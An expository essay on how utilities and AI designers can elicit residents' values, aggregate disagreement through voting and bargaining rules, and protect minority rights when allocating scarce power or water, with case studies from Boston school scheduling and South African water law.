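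One of the five kept his rules although they predicted only 76 percent of his later answers, compared with 90 percent for the learned model. He thought policy should come from principles, not individual cases. A staff member prioritized poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. The way a utility asks can therefore change which value ranks highest, and using both methods at least reveals the difference.

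For each donation, every model ranked the eligible recipients, a voting rule combined the rankings, and a dispatcher chose from the top twelve. Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, on which 0 means every organization receives the same number of donations and 100 means one receives them all. The dispatchers' choices scored 68 and the algorithm scored 42. The algorithm's median trip was also shorter, at 5.5 miles compared with 6.15.

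The nonprofit had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives, and participants had spent hours weighing one against the other. In the test, the old system was worse on both fairness and driving distance. A utility should run the same check before asking residents what they would give up, since part of an apparent trade-off may only be bad scheduling. The result is limited evidence about participation, because it came from historical data and because staff of the recipient organizations spoke for the people who ate the food, who took no part themselves.

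Keeping a model for each person can also help protect minority groups. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) criticize the common practice of pooling everybody's paired answers without recording who gave them, which can give these groups too little weight. They instead calculate how much each person gains or loses from all of a system's decisions together. A designer can then look for the settings that give the greatest total benefit while keeping the harm to any person or group below a limit.

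Their method models each person's view as a weighted sum of the listed features. This can fail badly for medical equipment. If a ventilator has a four-hour battery, the fifth hour without power matters far more than the first four, but a single weight per hour would count them all equally. Adding "hours beyond battery life" as a feature solves the problem, but only if someone helping to choose the features knows about the battery.

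### People who change their answers

Most surveys of this kind question each person once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people who should receive a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks, repeating six of the questions each time. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, participants almost never changed their answers to the easy questions, but they departed from their usual answers to the three controversial ones 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent.

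Carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistency, because people took longer over the answers that broke their pattern. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Two models of the same person, fitted to different sessions, agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, compared with about 73 percent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting itself, since models of an imaginary person who follows fixed rules agreed on only about 89 percent.

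Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that participants changed 6 to 20 percent of their answers, depending on the question. Some appeared to simplify their reasoning over time and consider fewer facts about each patient. Others varied without any clear direction. Models predicted the unstable participants' answers less well, and the models' errors grew with time. Keswani and colleagues do not think a designer should always prefer the later answer. A change of mind deserves respect if it comes from reflection but not if it comes from tiredness, and a designer cannot tell which has happened from the choices alone.

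Random changes in people's answers partly cancel out in a large group, but they still distort the weights. Suppose residents answer the ventilator question consistently, but on the closer question about 100 extra homes, everyone gives the opposite of their real view 15 percent of the time. The 60 percent majority shrinks to 57 percent. The ranking stays the same, but one ventilator user now counts for about 780 homes instead of 540. This is another reason to trust the ranking more than the weights.

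A utility can repeat some questions a few weeks later, ask people why they changed their minds, and treat options as tied if their ranking reverses. It should be careful with software that chooses each new question based on earlier answers, a method meant to shorten the survey. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the method's success depends on assumptions about how much people's answers vary.

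### Discussion in groups

Citizens' assemblies, such as Climate Assembly UK, end with members voting on recommendations. In deliberative polling, which is shorter, a random sample answers the same survey before and after a weekend of discussion. Eight Texas electric utilities held such polls between 1996 and 1998. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable power rose from about half to more than four-fifths, and the utilities used the results in their plans for new supply. However, the customers were choosing what to build for everyone and did not have to decide whose power to cut.

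Online opinion mapping works with larger groups. On Polis, an open-source platform, people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that all the groups support. Taiwan used it in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. People who disagreed about the company agreed on points such as passenger insurance, and the government included several of them in its rules. The output was again a set of requirements for a service, which is closer to a list of constraints than to a set of weights.

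A group's conclusions can also go directly into an algorithm. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a citizens' committee that agreed on the fields in which projects should have an effect. Those fields then became parameters of the rule that divided a budget among the projects. A panel on power cuts could likewise define the categories of protected building before anyone runs the load-shedding software.

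Safety thresholds are harder to discuss because they involve rare events. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from a British government research agency, offered £3.4 million for work on the social side of AI that manages physical systems. It listed public deliberation about safety specifications and acceptable risk as an open problem. It also mentions the societal risk curve, a tool the nuclear and aviation industries already use. The curve plots numbers of deaths against how often events that kill at least that many people occur. A panel could draw the highest curve it would accept, and an engineer could compare the controller's simulated failures with that curve.

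### What discussion changed in Montréal

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports on two projects in Montréal that examined how residents disagree about public space. In one, Street Review, 28 residents produced more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street welcoming or unwelcoming, which the researchers condensed into accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve people then rated pictures of 20 streets, first alone and later in small groups.

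Different social groups rated the same streets differently, and Mushkani argues that these differences were systematic. Ratings of practicality and aesthetics were almost unrelated, so a single quality score would have hidden a choice about which matters more. In his doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), he adds that people agreed more about some visible features than about inclusivity, and that discussion narrowed some disagreements without ending them.

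The group ratings differed from the averages of the individual ones because people noticed new things in the pictures or changed their minds about what a criterion meant. A utility that surveys a town's residents at home may therefore get different answers than one that surveys them after a discussion. Answers given after discussion come with reasons, which help when someone later has to apply the answers to a case the group never considered.

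Mushkani's team also trained a model on the ratings and used it to score 45,000 street images, with separate scores for six social groups. The model accurately predicted ratings left out of its training, explaining 89 percent of their variation. But only 12 people rated the images, so each group's score rests on very few people's ratings. The images also cannot show whether people get harassed on those streets.

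The other project, LIVS, asked residents to compare AI-generated pictures of public spaces and allowed them to answer "neutral". After training an image model on residents' preferences, the researchers collected 2,100 new comparisons between its pictures and those of the original model. Residents preferred the trained model in 700 comparisons and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100, or 52.4 percent. The trained model won a third of all comparisons, but leaving out the neutral answers raises its share to 70 percent, which sounds like a clear public mandate.

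Neutral answers were more common when the pictures looked alike or when the question depended on something the picture did not show. A survey about power cuts should also allow neutral answers. If half the residents cannot choose between two blocks, the survey may have left out a fact they need, or they may think the blocks should take turns.

Mushkani proposes that a city keep a "value register", a dated record of which criteria people have agreed on and which they still dispute. An engineer could automate the agreed ones and leave the disputed ones to a person or further discussion. The next section covers how to decide when a dispute continues.

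### Written principles

People can also write down how they want an AI system to behave. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them using Polis. They called the project Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trained a version of its Claude model on the resulting principles and compared it with a version trained on principles the company wrote. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests and was about as capable.

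CIP's *Community Models* describes a later attempt to let any group do this. Members propose principles and vote on them, and a principle passes only if it has high support in every opinion group. The chatbot drafts an answer to each user question, checks it against the principles and revises it. Journalists in Sri Lanka, digital influencers in Nigeria and a community of people returning from long prison terms all completed the process. The people returning from prison asked for a chatbot that would always send people to a lawyer before a parole officer. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed this need.

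The three groups then hardly used their chatbots. CIP found that people could get what they wanted from an ordinary chatbot by wording their requests well, and concluded that collective rules are more useful where no individual can control the outcome, as with a hospital's triage system. A power grid fits that description even better, since its users have no way to request an exception. CIP also found that participants agreed easily on abstract values such as fairness but struggled to define the behavior they wanted. It now suggests starting with specific failures.

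Principles written for a chatbot can guide a physical controller only indirectly. A chatbot can read its principles and revise a draft to follow them, but a conventional controller compares numbers and cannot interpret "be considerate toward people with disabilities". A language model could interpret such principles, but automatic frequency protection has to act within a fraction of a second, and the nine cybersecurity agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

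The people who write the specification can still use the principles. They might turn the one about disability into a rule that no registered ventilator user loses power for longer than their battery lasts, then ask residents whether this is what they meant. Language models could help with slower work, such as checking a draft plan for conflicts with the principles before an engineer reviews it.

### Boston's school start times

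In 2017, Boston's school district had to withdraw a new school schedule within weeks of approving it, even though the district had set clear goals, used an algorithm that met them and held a large public consultation. School buses are not critical infrastructure in the legal sense, but the district faced the same kind of problem as a utility in a shortage, because it had a limited number of buses and someone had to take the inconvenient times.

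School districts often stagger start times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning, as Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain in *Optimizing schools’ start time and bus routes*. The three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had won the district's competition to improve its routes and start times. Their algorithm aimed to start high schools later, end elementary schools earlier, and reduce the gap in start times between white and minority students, according to law professor Ellen Goodman's essay *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). It also had to serve students with disabilities and save money.

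The plan did well by those measures. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the share of students in grades 7 to 12 starting at 8 a.m. or later would have risen from 27 percent to more than 94 percent. Under the old schedule, 39 percent of white students started between 8 and 9 a.m., and they were the only major racial or ethnic group for whom that was the most common start time. Under the new schedule, about 54 percent of students in every major group would have started in that hour. The district could also have saved up to $15 million a year, in addition to its savings from better routes.

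The consultation also involved about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, by Goodman's count, and included 17 community meetings. Boston Public Schools' slides show that most of these people answered a survey, which drew replies from the parents of about 7,500 students and from about 2,100 staff. The survey had already shown that parents within every school wanted opposite things, according to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Superintendent Tommy Chang still said of later high school starts that "that's what the community has asked for", as quoted in Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*.

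Families learned how the plan would affect them in December 2017, when the district published each school's new times. About 105 of the 125 schools would change their hours. WGBH (2017) explained that the district had to start younger children earlier to keep transport costs down. Some elementary schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. Jamaica Plain News named three schools in its neighborhood, the Hennigan, the Manning and the Mission Hill, that would start at least two hours earlier.

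Parents objected that young children would lose sleep and that families would have to pay for more hours of after-school care. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 people testified against the schedule, and five city councilors asked for a delay. On December 22, Chang withdrew the plan, saying it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept the algorithm's bus routes. Goodman reports that this cut the number of routes by nearly 50 and saved $3 million to $5 million a year.

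The MIT team noticed that most of the critics came from wealthier areas, and some may have been defending their good start times. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, arguing that low-income households have less flexibility and would find the new times harder to manage. The algorithm distributed desirable start times equally among racial groups, but it apparently did not account for the disruption to families' routines, which is hardest on parents who cannot move their shifts.

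Goodman mainly criticizes the consultation for never showing families how their own schedules might change or letting them try out the model. The district had asked people about later starts for teenagers, but they had not agreed to 7:15 starts for six-year-olds in exchange. She thinks that if families could have experimented with an early version, they might have put more weight on stability, even if that made the schedule somewhat less equitable. She concedes that too many families might have found the plan unacceptable however the district explained it.

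A utility should therefore show people the consequences for named places before asking them to agree. A reasonable objection is that people who see their own street on the list will defend it instead of thinking about fairness. Lee and colleagues left addresses out of their paired questions to avoid answers based on assumptions about who lived there.

Both approaches are useful if they come in the right order. Residents can first set the weights and limits using anonymous cases, before they know which answer would favor them. The utility then runs the controller on a past shortage and lets every household look up how many hours of power it would have lost under the old list and the proposed one. Residents should be able to change a setting and see who else would lose power as a result, and they should have time to do this before the vote.

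## Settling disagreement, and protecting rights from the majority

Residents will usually still disagree after they have tried out the settings and seen who loses under each. Somebody then has to combine their answers into one decision, using a procedure called an aggregation rule. Majority vote is the most familiar, but other rules can produce a different winner from the same answers, so choosing a rule is also a choice between values.

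### Four ways to choose among three plans

Suppose a shortage of water or power affects three districts, which hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of the people. Engineers offer three plans. The top half of the table gives the percentage of each district's need that each plan meets. The bottom half gives the results under four aggregation rules, with each rule's winner in bold.

| | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan R |
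|---|---|---|---|
| Largest district (60% of people) | 98 | 85 | 83 |
| Middle district (30%) | 90 | 85 | 83 |
| Smallest district (10%) | 20 | 85 | 99 |
| Majority vote (share of first choices) | **90%** | 0% | 10% |
| Population average | **87.8** | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| Worst-off district | 20 | **85** | 83 |
| Product of the three shares | 0.18 | 0.61 | **0.68** |

Majority vote picks P because 90 percent of people live in districts that do best under it. A vote records which plan each person prefers, but not how much is at stake for them. The result would have been the same if P had met 84 percent of the smallest district's need instead of 20 percent.

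The population average does reflect the size of each gain and loss. Compared with Q, P gives 60 percent of people 13 more points, 30 percent 5 more, and the remaining 10 percent 65 fewer. The average therefore rises by 7.8 + 1.5 − 6.5 = 2.8 points. This calculation assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone, which is doubtful for water, since a household drinks the first few liters and may use the last few on the lawn. If demand is proportional to population, P also gives the smallest district a disparity ratio of about 17.

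The worst-off test, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks plans only by their worst result. Q ranks first under this test, and would still rank above a plan that met 99, 99 and 84 percent of need. The test can therefore leave most people much worse off to spare a few a tiny loss.

Multiplying the shares is a simple version of the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. A product responds to proportional changes. Moving from Q to R reduces supply by about 2 percent in each of two districts and raises it by about 16 percent in the smallest, so R has the higher product. Multiplying all of one district's scores by a constant does not change the ranking, which is useful because nobody has to decide whether a point in one district is worth as much as a point in another.

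But this calculation treats the districts as three equal parties. If it gives each person equal weight instead, by raising each district's share to the power of its population share, Q narrowly beats R. Nash's own solution multiplies together the parties' gains over what each would get if talks failed. Suppose failure means going back to an old plan that meets 80, 80 and 20 percent of need. The product of the gains is then 0 for P, 1,625 for Q and 711 for R, so Q wins again. A utility that says it used Nash bargaining should therefore say who the parties were and what would have happened without a deal.

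Residents should therefore settle the rule, like the weights, before they know which plan it would favor.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of aggregation rules. Its most famous result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that take people's rankings of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group. Arrow asked that such a rule work whatever rankings people submit, and that its output be consistent, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group should too. Finally, the group's ranking of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group's ranking always follows one particular person's. (*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) calls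 an AI system that ignores everyone's stated preferences an even more extreme form of dictatorship.)

Majority votes can produce inconsistent preferences. If three districts of equal size rank a utility's plans P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, then two thirds of people prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R, and two thirds prefer R to P. Whichever plan the utility adopts, two thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative, and in a series of head-to-head votes, whoever sets the order can determine the winner.

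The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a person ranks below it, always produces a consistent order but violates Arrow's last condition. Utilities may use it without knowing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that pooling everybody's paired choices and fitting a single Bradley–Terry score to each option ranks the options exactly as Borda would, provided the data are complete and the scores are unrestricted. In the three-district example, Borda gives P 180 points per 100 people, Q 100 and R 20.

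Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicate options can distort the result. Suppose the engineers add nine more versions of Q, each slightly worse for everyone than the last. P now beats 11 options on 90 ballots, for 990 points. The original Q beats ten options on every ballot, for 1,000 points, and wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about P or Q. Here the extra options help the smallest district, but an engineer could just as easily use them to hurt it.

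Two other methods, DPO and NLHF, train language models on human comparisons. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) shows that both can make an option less likely to be chosen when it gains support. With DPO, this can happen when a voter who ranks the option first joins. With NLHF, it can happen when a voter moves the option up their ranking, unless a tuning parameter is high enough.

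Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so it does not show that fair group decisions are impossible. The population average, the worst-off test and the product avoid it because they also use amounts. Someone must measure those amounts and, for the first two rules, compare them across people. A utility is better placed to do this than most organizations because it has meters, though meters do not measure how badly a household needed the water.

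### The case for choosing the rule openly

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers already combine people's conflicting judgments when they train on them, usually in a way that is hard to see. The researchers want developers to decide openly whose views to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, miss fewer relevant facts and win wider support. In one proposal, a jury ranks the possible responses to each question and a stated rule combines the rankings before training begins. In another, software models each person separately and combines the models' ratings, much as the food-donation project did.

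They wrote mainly about chatbots, but their point about strategic answers applies directly to a panel that sets thresholds. Suppose one member wants to limit power cuts to three hours and two members want six. If the panel takes the average, the limit is five hours. The first member could lower it to four, closer to what she wants, by answering zero, so she has a reason to exaggerate. If the panel takes the median, the limit is six hours whatever she answers. She then has no reason to exaggerate, but she also has no influence, even if she asked for three hours because that is how long her ventilator's battery lasts.

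*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) doubts that social choice can settle whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. That seems right, since voting on a voting rule requires another voting rule. In practice, the choice is made by whatever procedure the law gives the council or utility board, usually a simple majority. The majority therefore also chooses the rule for combining views, unless a wider body has put some outcomes beyond the majority's power.

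*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) proposes a more modest approach, in which AI systems follow social preferences only where these are clearly established. Everyone in the three districts would prefer Q to a plan that met 80 percent of need everywhere, so a controller could safely discard the 80 percent plan. It could not choose among P, Q and R on this basis, because somebody loses under each of them, and it cannot wait for agreement during a shortage.

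### A right as a limit, a weight or a veto

A limit excludes some plans before anyone votes. If every district must receive at least 80 percent of its need, this rules out P. Q then wins under majority vote, the population average and the worst-off test, and only the unweighted product still ranks R first. Agreeing on one limit thus settles most of the argument about aggregation rules. But the level matters a great deal, because a limit of 84 percent would also exclude R, and one of 86 percent would exclude every plan.

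The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rights "side constraints", because they restrict how anyone may pursue a goal and are not part of the goal. Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, but accepted that a government may override a right to protect a more important one or prevent a catastrophe. A controller cannot detect a catastrophe unless its designers have defined what counts as one, so the specification must include any such exception, with a measurable trigger.

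A heavy weight cannot fully protect a right, although it looks more flexible. Suppose each resident of the smallest district counts *w* times in the population average. P wins while *w* is below about 1.4, and R wins above that. No value of *w* makes Q win, so a weight cannot express a claim to an equal share. At *w* = 100, the controller would take ten points from 90 percent of the population to give the smallest district one more point, even if that district already had nearly everything it needed. A large enough group can also outweigh a person with any fixed weight, as happened to the ventilator user who counted for 540 homes. Weights are still the better tool for claims that come in degrees, such as comfort.

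A veto gives the decision to the person or group whom the right protects. Unlike a fixed limit, it lets the holder consent to an exception. For example, a ventilator user who has bought a large home battery might agree to lose power for an evening so that a neighbor can keep it. But people can't exercise a veto at three in the morning while the grid is failing, so the veto has to apply when the utility adopts its plan. The holder can also use a veto to extract unrelated concessions.

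One question in settling disagreement is how large a group should be before it can veto a plan. In 2024, Britain's ARIA asked researchers for voting or bargaining methods that could handle irreconcilable differences in people's goals and tolerance of risk. It now funds a team led by Markus Brill to combine people's safety preferences, though it has since cancelled the part of the program meant to build a general-purpose AI workflow.

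*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), one of the team's papers, is about which options a society should rule out before anyone chooses among the rest. One example is deciding which actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. The researchers give three grounds for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a united minority, or a clearly better option exists.

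To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a veto that grows with the size of the group. A group can block an option if none of its members accepts it and they all prefer a large enough share of the menu to it. That share must be more than 100 percent minus the group's share of the population. The smallest district has 10 percent of the people, so it would have to prefer more than 90 percent of the options to P. It prefers only two of the three, Q and R, so it cannot block P. A group with the same preferences would need more than a third of the population. Dong and colleagues recommend a version that compares the size of the group with the number of people who accept the option. Under that version, if everybody else accepts P, the group needs more than a quarter of the population.

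The method can still exclude P when a clearly better option exists, such as when everyone accepts Q and the smallest district rejects P. However, the 90 percent who like P could prevent this by falsely declaring Q unacceptable. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully and leave open what happens when they do not.

They also tested their methods in 60 trials based on a survey about who should get a kidney. In 37 of the trials, a rule that admitted every option a majority accepted let through options that a minority had strong grounds to block. The basic veto avoided that, but in all 60 trials it admitted at least one option that most people rejected. The recommended version avoided both problems.

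A proportional veto is useful for groups of some size, but it does little for very small ones. If one resident in a thousand depends on powered equipment, those residents can block only about the worst thousandth of the options. Such groups still need a fixed limit, ideally one that each person can waive.

### When rights conflict with what everyone wants

Even very modest rights can conflict with the seemingly indisputable principle that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the group should too. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He supposed that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of outcomes, for example on a matter in their own home. He showed that no rule can respect both these rights and unanimous preferences for every combination of preferences people might have.

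In a hypothetical case, a utility has one trial unit of an AI that controls home heating, which could go to either of two neighbors, Ana and Ben. Each has the right to decide whether the AI runs their own heating. Ana distrusts it and would prefer that nobody have it, but she would rather take it herself than let Ben have it, because she thinks he would trust it too readily. Ben is enthusiastic about the AI and would happily take the unit, but he would prefer that Ana have it, because he thinks it would change her mind.

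Every outcome violates either a right or the principle of unanimity. Giving the unit to Ana overrides her right to refuse it, and giving it to nobody overrides Ben's right to accept it. Giving it to Ben violates unanimity, because both of them would prefer Ana to have it.

One reply is to disregard preferences about other people's homes. Ana's opinion of Ben's judgment and Ben's wish to convert Ana then no longer count, and Ben gets the unit. Sen thought unanimity was the weaker principle here, and later suggested that someone who respects other people's rights may not want all of their preferences to count. But it is hard to decide which preferences are meddling. A resident who objects to a neighbor's air conditioning during a shortage may be meddling, or may be worried about the transformer they share.

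In reply, Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people be allowed to give up their rights when it suits them. Ana could agree to take the unit if Ben goes without, and both would be happier. Sen answered that somebody would have to enforce the bargain, presumably by checking that Ana leaves the AI switched on, which is the kind of intrusion the right was meant to prevent. With medical equipment, poor households might also sell their protection because they need the money.

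Nozick and several later theorists argued that Sen had misdescribed rights. On their view, a right determines who may choose what, rather than ranking outcomes for society, and the outcome is whatever follows from people's choices. If Ana declines and Ben accepts, nobody has violated a right, even though both wish it had gone differently.

This last reply is the easiest to implement. Each home has a consent switch, and the software optimizes only within its permissions, so it sometimes misses a change that everyone would have liked. A specification should not guarantee both that the system will never override a household's choice and that it will always adopt an improvement everyone prefers. The paradox matters little for the three districts, where the dispute is over a scarce supply and no plan has unanimous support over another.

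### When two rights cannot both be met

If a utility held a separate vote in every shortage, the same majority could win every time. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) instead applies voting methods to whole policies, which specify what a system does in every situation it may face. A policy can include taking turns, which sometimes satisfies people whom no single plan would.

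*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), also from the ARIA-funded work, gives a procedure for finding such a mixture. Software proposes a mix of options, each party answers only yes or no, and the procedure ends with either a mix that everyone accepts or a proof that none exists. Suppose the three districts insist on at least 86, 84 and 80 percent of their need on average. No single plan meets all three minimums, but using P in one shortage out of five and R in the other four does, giving the districts 86.0, 84.4 and 83.2 percent.

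But in every fifth shortage, the smallest district still gets only 20 percent of the water it needs. Sharing by average is acceptable for garden watering, but nobody can make up for a week without drinking water by having plenty the next week. The right to a basic supply therefore has to hold in every shortage, and districts should take turns only with the water left over.

When the procedure proves that no acceptable mix exists, Choo and colleagues advise changing the options instead of searching longer for a compromise. For a utility, that could mean buying batteries, hiring water tankers or paying a factory to shut down for the day. All of these take preparation, so utilities should look for clashing rights well before a shortage.

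If a shortage has already begun, some right will not be fully met. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) studies what to choose when every option falls below somebody's minimum. The method measures how far each option falls short of each person's minimum and combines these shortfalls using a single adjustable number, *p*. At *p* = 1, it minimizes the average shortfall. As *p* rises, it gives more weight to the largest shortfall.

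Suppose three clinics each have a right to a minimum number of hours of power. Under the first plan, one clinic falls five hours short and the other two get their minimum. Under the second, all three fall two hours short. The average shortfall is about 1.7 hours under the first plan and 2 hours under the second, so with *p* = 1 the method selects the first plan, which leaves one clinic far short. With *p* = 2 it already selects the second, which spreads the loss.

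Whether to spread the loss across clinics or concentrate it on one depends on how the harm happens. If a clinic's refrigerated medicines spoil as soon as the clinic falls below its minimum, spreading the loss ruins three stocks instead of one. Teh and Goldberg note that counting the unmet requirements is appropriate in such cases. If each extra hour does much more harm than the last, spreading the loss is kinder. Someone with medical knowledge has to determine which case applies before a panel can sensibly choose *p*.

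Teh and Goldberg also show that yes-or-no answers do not always reveal how badly an option fails someone, and that one person's shortfall is not automatically comparable with another's. A utility can at least measure shortfalls in hours, but an hour without dialysis and an hour without heating are different harms, and *p* does not determine how to compare them.

Where two claims are equally urgent and the utility cannot split the supply, a lottery gives each person the same chance. When the numbers are unequal, say one patient against five, most philosophers would save the five, but John Taurek argued in 1977 for tossing a coin. Losing out does not cancel a person's claim, so the utility still owes them a warning, help such as transport to a place with power, and compensation afterwards. The plan should include these duties alongside the order of cuts.

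None of the ARIA-funded papers described here tests its method on a power or water network. They rely on theorems, simulations and reanalyzed survey data, so a utility would be the first to find out how residents react to being asked for a number like *p*.

### Separate values on a shared pipe

Much of this difficulty would disappear if each community could have its own AI settings. *Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes a similar system called Community-Defined AI Value Pluralism. Self-organized communities write value profiles, which are machine-readable statements of their preferences, rights and duties. One of Mayer's examples is a rule that canceling a subscription must not take more steps than signing up. A person can belong to several communities and choose which profiles are active at any moment. Members who dislike a profile can copy it, change it and leave, which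 programmers call forking. No community may override a set of meta-rules that are drawn from human rights, law and widely shared ethical norms, and approved through a democratic process.

The proposal works best where one person's setting does not affect another's, as with a news feed. It works less well for two neighborhoods on one water main. Suppose one is on a hill 20 meters above the other, so its water pressure is about two bars lower. Residents in the valley want three bars at their taps, because higher pressure causes more leaks, but that leaves the hill with one bar, too little for a decent shower upstairs. Each neighborhood can publish and activate its own profile, but the pump still produces one pressure. Forking does not help, because both neighborhoods would still share the main. Conitzer and colleagues similarly note that letting dissatisfied groups build their own AI may be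 impossible when one system has to cover everybody.

Mayer says the platform applies transparent, predefined strategies to conflicts in shared spaces, but does not say what those strategies should be. The community therefore still needs an aggregation rule, and all the disagreements about P, Q and R return. The meta-rules do help, since a minimum pressure at every tap would be a limit that the valley could not vote away. Mayer acknowledges that large, well-funded communities might dominate small ones and calls for mechanisms to protect minorities, but does not specify these either. The framework is an untested design.

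Parts of it would still be useful to a utility. Household profiles could govern choices behind the meter, such as which appliances to switch off first when the home has to use less power. A district could have its own profile for the order of its power cuts, provided it still cuts its full share of demand. Engineers can sometimes split a shared setting into separate ones. For example, a booster pump at the bottom of the hill would let each neighborhood have the pressure it wants, though the neighborhoods would then have to settle who pays for it.

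The most transferable idea comes from Mayer's discussion of predictive policing, in which a police department would have to publish its priorities as numerical weights, for example 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor infractions. Anyone could test a vendor's software against those priorities before the department bought it. A utility could publish its limits, weights and aggregation rule, and the order in which it would relax those limits. Residents of the smallest district could then learn before the next shortage that the utility had chosen plan P.

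## Turning agreed values into testable requirements

Suppose a residents' panel agrees that a water company must share shortages fairly, and the company's contract with its software vendor says "the controller shall treat all districts fairly". No test can show that the controller has broken this requirement, because the vendor can call any outcome fair. A testable version might cap each district's disparity ratio at 1.2 over any 24 hours of a shortage, calculated from the district meters. An engineer could then run the controller on data from last summer's drought and find that one district's ratio reached 1.7.

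A specification consists of testable requirements. Turning a panel's agreed values into such requirements involves several choices, and someone who never attended the panel often makes those choices.

### From value to norm to number

In *Design for values*, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel (2024) arranges these choices in a hierarchy. Values, such as safety, are at the top. Norms come next and express what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements, which an engineer can build and test, are at the bottom. One of his examples, in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), is housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, a norm is that each hen has enough living space, and a requirement is at least 450 square centimeters of floor per hen. That is less than the area of a sheet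 of office paper, so a requirement can be derived from a value and still do little to further it.

Engineers can also work up the hierarchy, from a requirement to the value behind it. For example, an engineer who inherits a minimum pressure setting can ask what it is for, and may find a value that nobody wrote down.

South Africa has worked through such a chain for water, and its courts have argued over the number it ends with. Its constitution gives everyone a right of access to sufficient water. A 1997 law defines a basic supply as enough "to support life and personal hygiene", and a regulation from the South African government (2001) sets the figures. The table presents these as a chain starting from dignity.

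| Level | South Africa's choice | Another defensible choice | Reason to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Dignity | Public health alone | Why avoiding disease is not enough |
| Norm | No household without water for drinking and hygiene | No household with much less than its neighbors | Why a minimum matters more than equality |
| Volume | 25 liters per person per day, or 6,000 per household per month | 42 or 50 liters per person per day | Which uses the water has to cover |
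| Access | A supply within 200 meters, at 10 liters per minute or more | A tap in every home | Cost of pipes, and who carries the water |
| Interruption | No more than seven full days a year without supply | No single interruption over 48 hours | Whether one long outage is worse than many short ones |
| Backup | 10 liters per person per day once an interruption passes 24 hours | The full 25 liters | What tankers can deliver |

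The lower rows do not follow automatically from the upper ones. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a farm technology project, calls the relationship between the levels "not deductive". To test each step, it helps to ask whether the lower item serves the higher one and whether meeting the lower item would be enough to satisfy the higher one.

Five residents of Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, went to court to challenge Johannesburg's policy of giving each account 6,000 free liters of water a month. The High Court ordered the city to provide 50 liters per person per day, and the Supreme Court of Appeal reduced this to 42, according to the Constitutional Court's judgment in *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (O'Regan, 2009). The Mail & Guardian reported that the appeal judges arrived at 42 by weighing expert evidence on drinking, preparing food and flushing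 toilets. A household with a pit latrine would need less, so the number depends on a prior choice about which uses to count.

The Constitutional Court set both orders aside and left the city's policy in place. ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others* explains that the court held that the right requires the state to take reasonable measures within its resources, not to supply everyone with sufficient water on demand. A utility therefore cannot count on a court to derive the number it needs from a constitutional right.

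The choice of unit mattered as much as the number. The word "or" in the regulation let the city count accounts instead of people. A monthly allowance of 6,000 liters is about 200 liters a day, or 25 liters each for a household of eight. Twenty people lived on the property of the first applicant, Lindiwe Mazibuko, and if they shared one account's allowance, each had about 10 liters.

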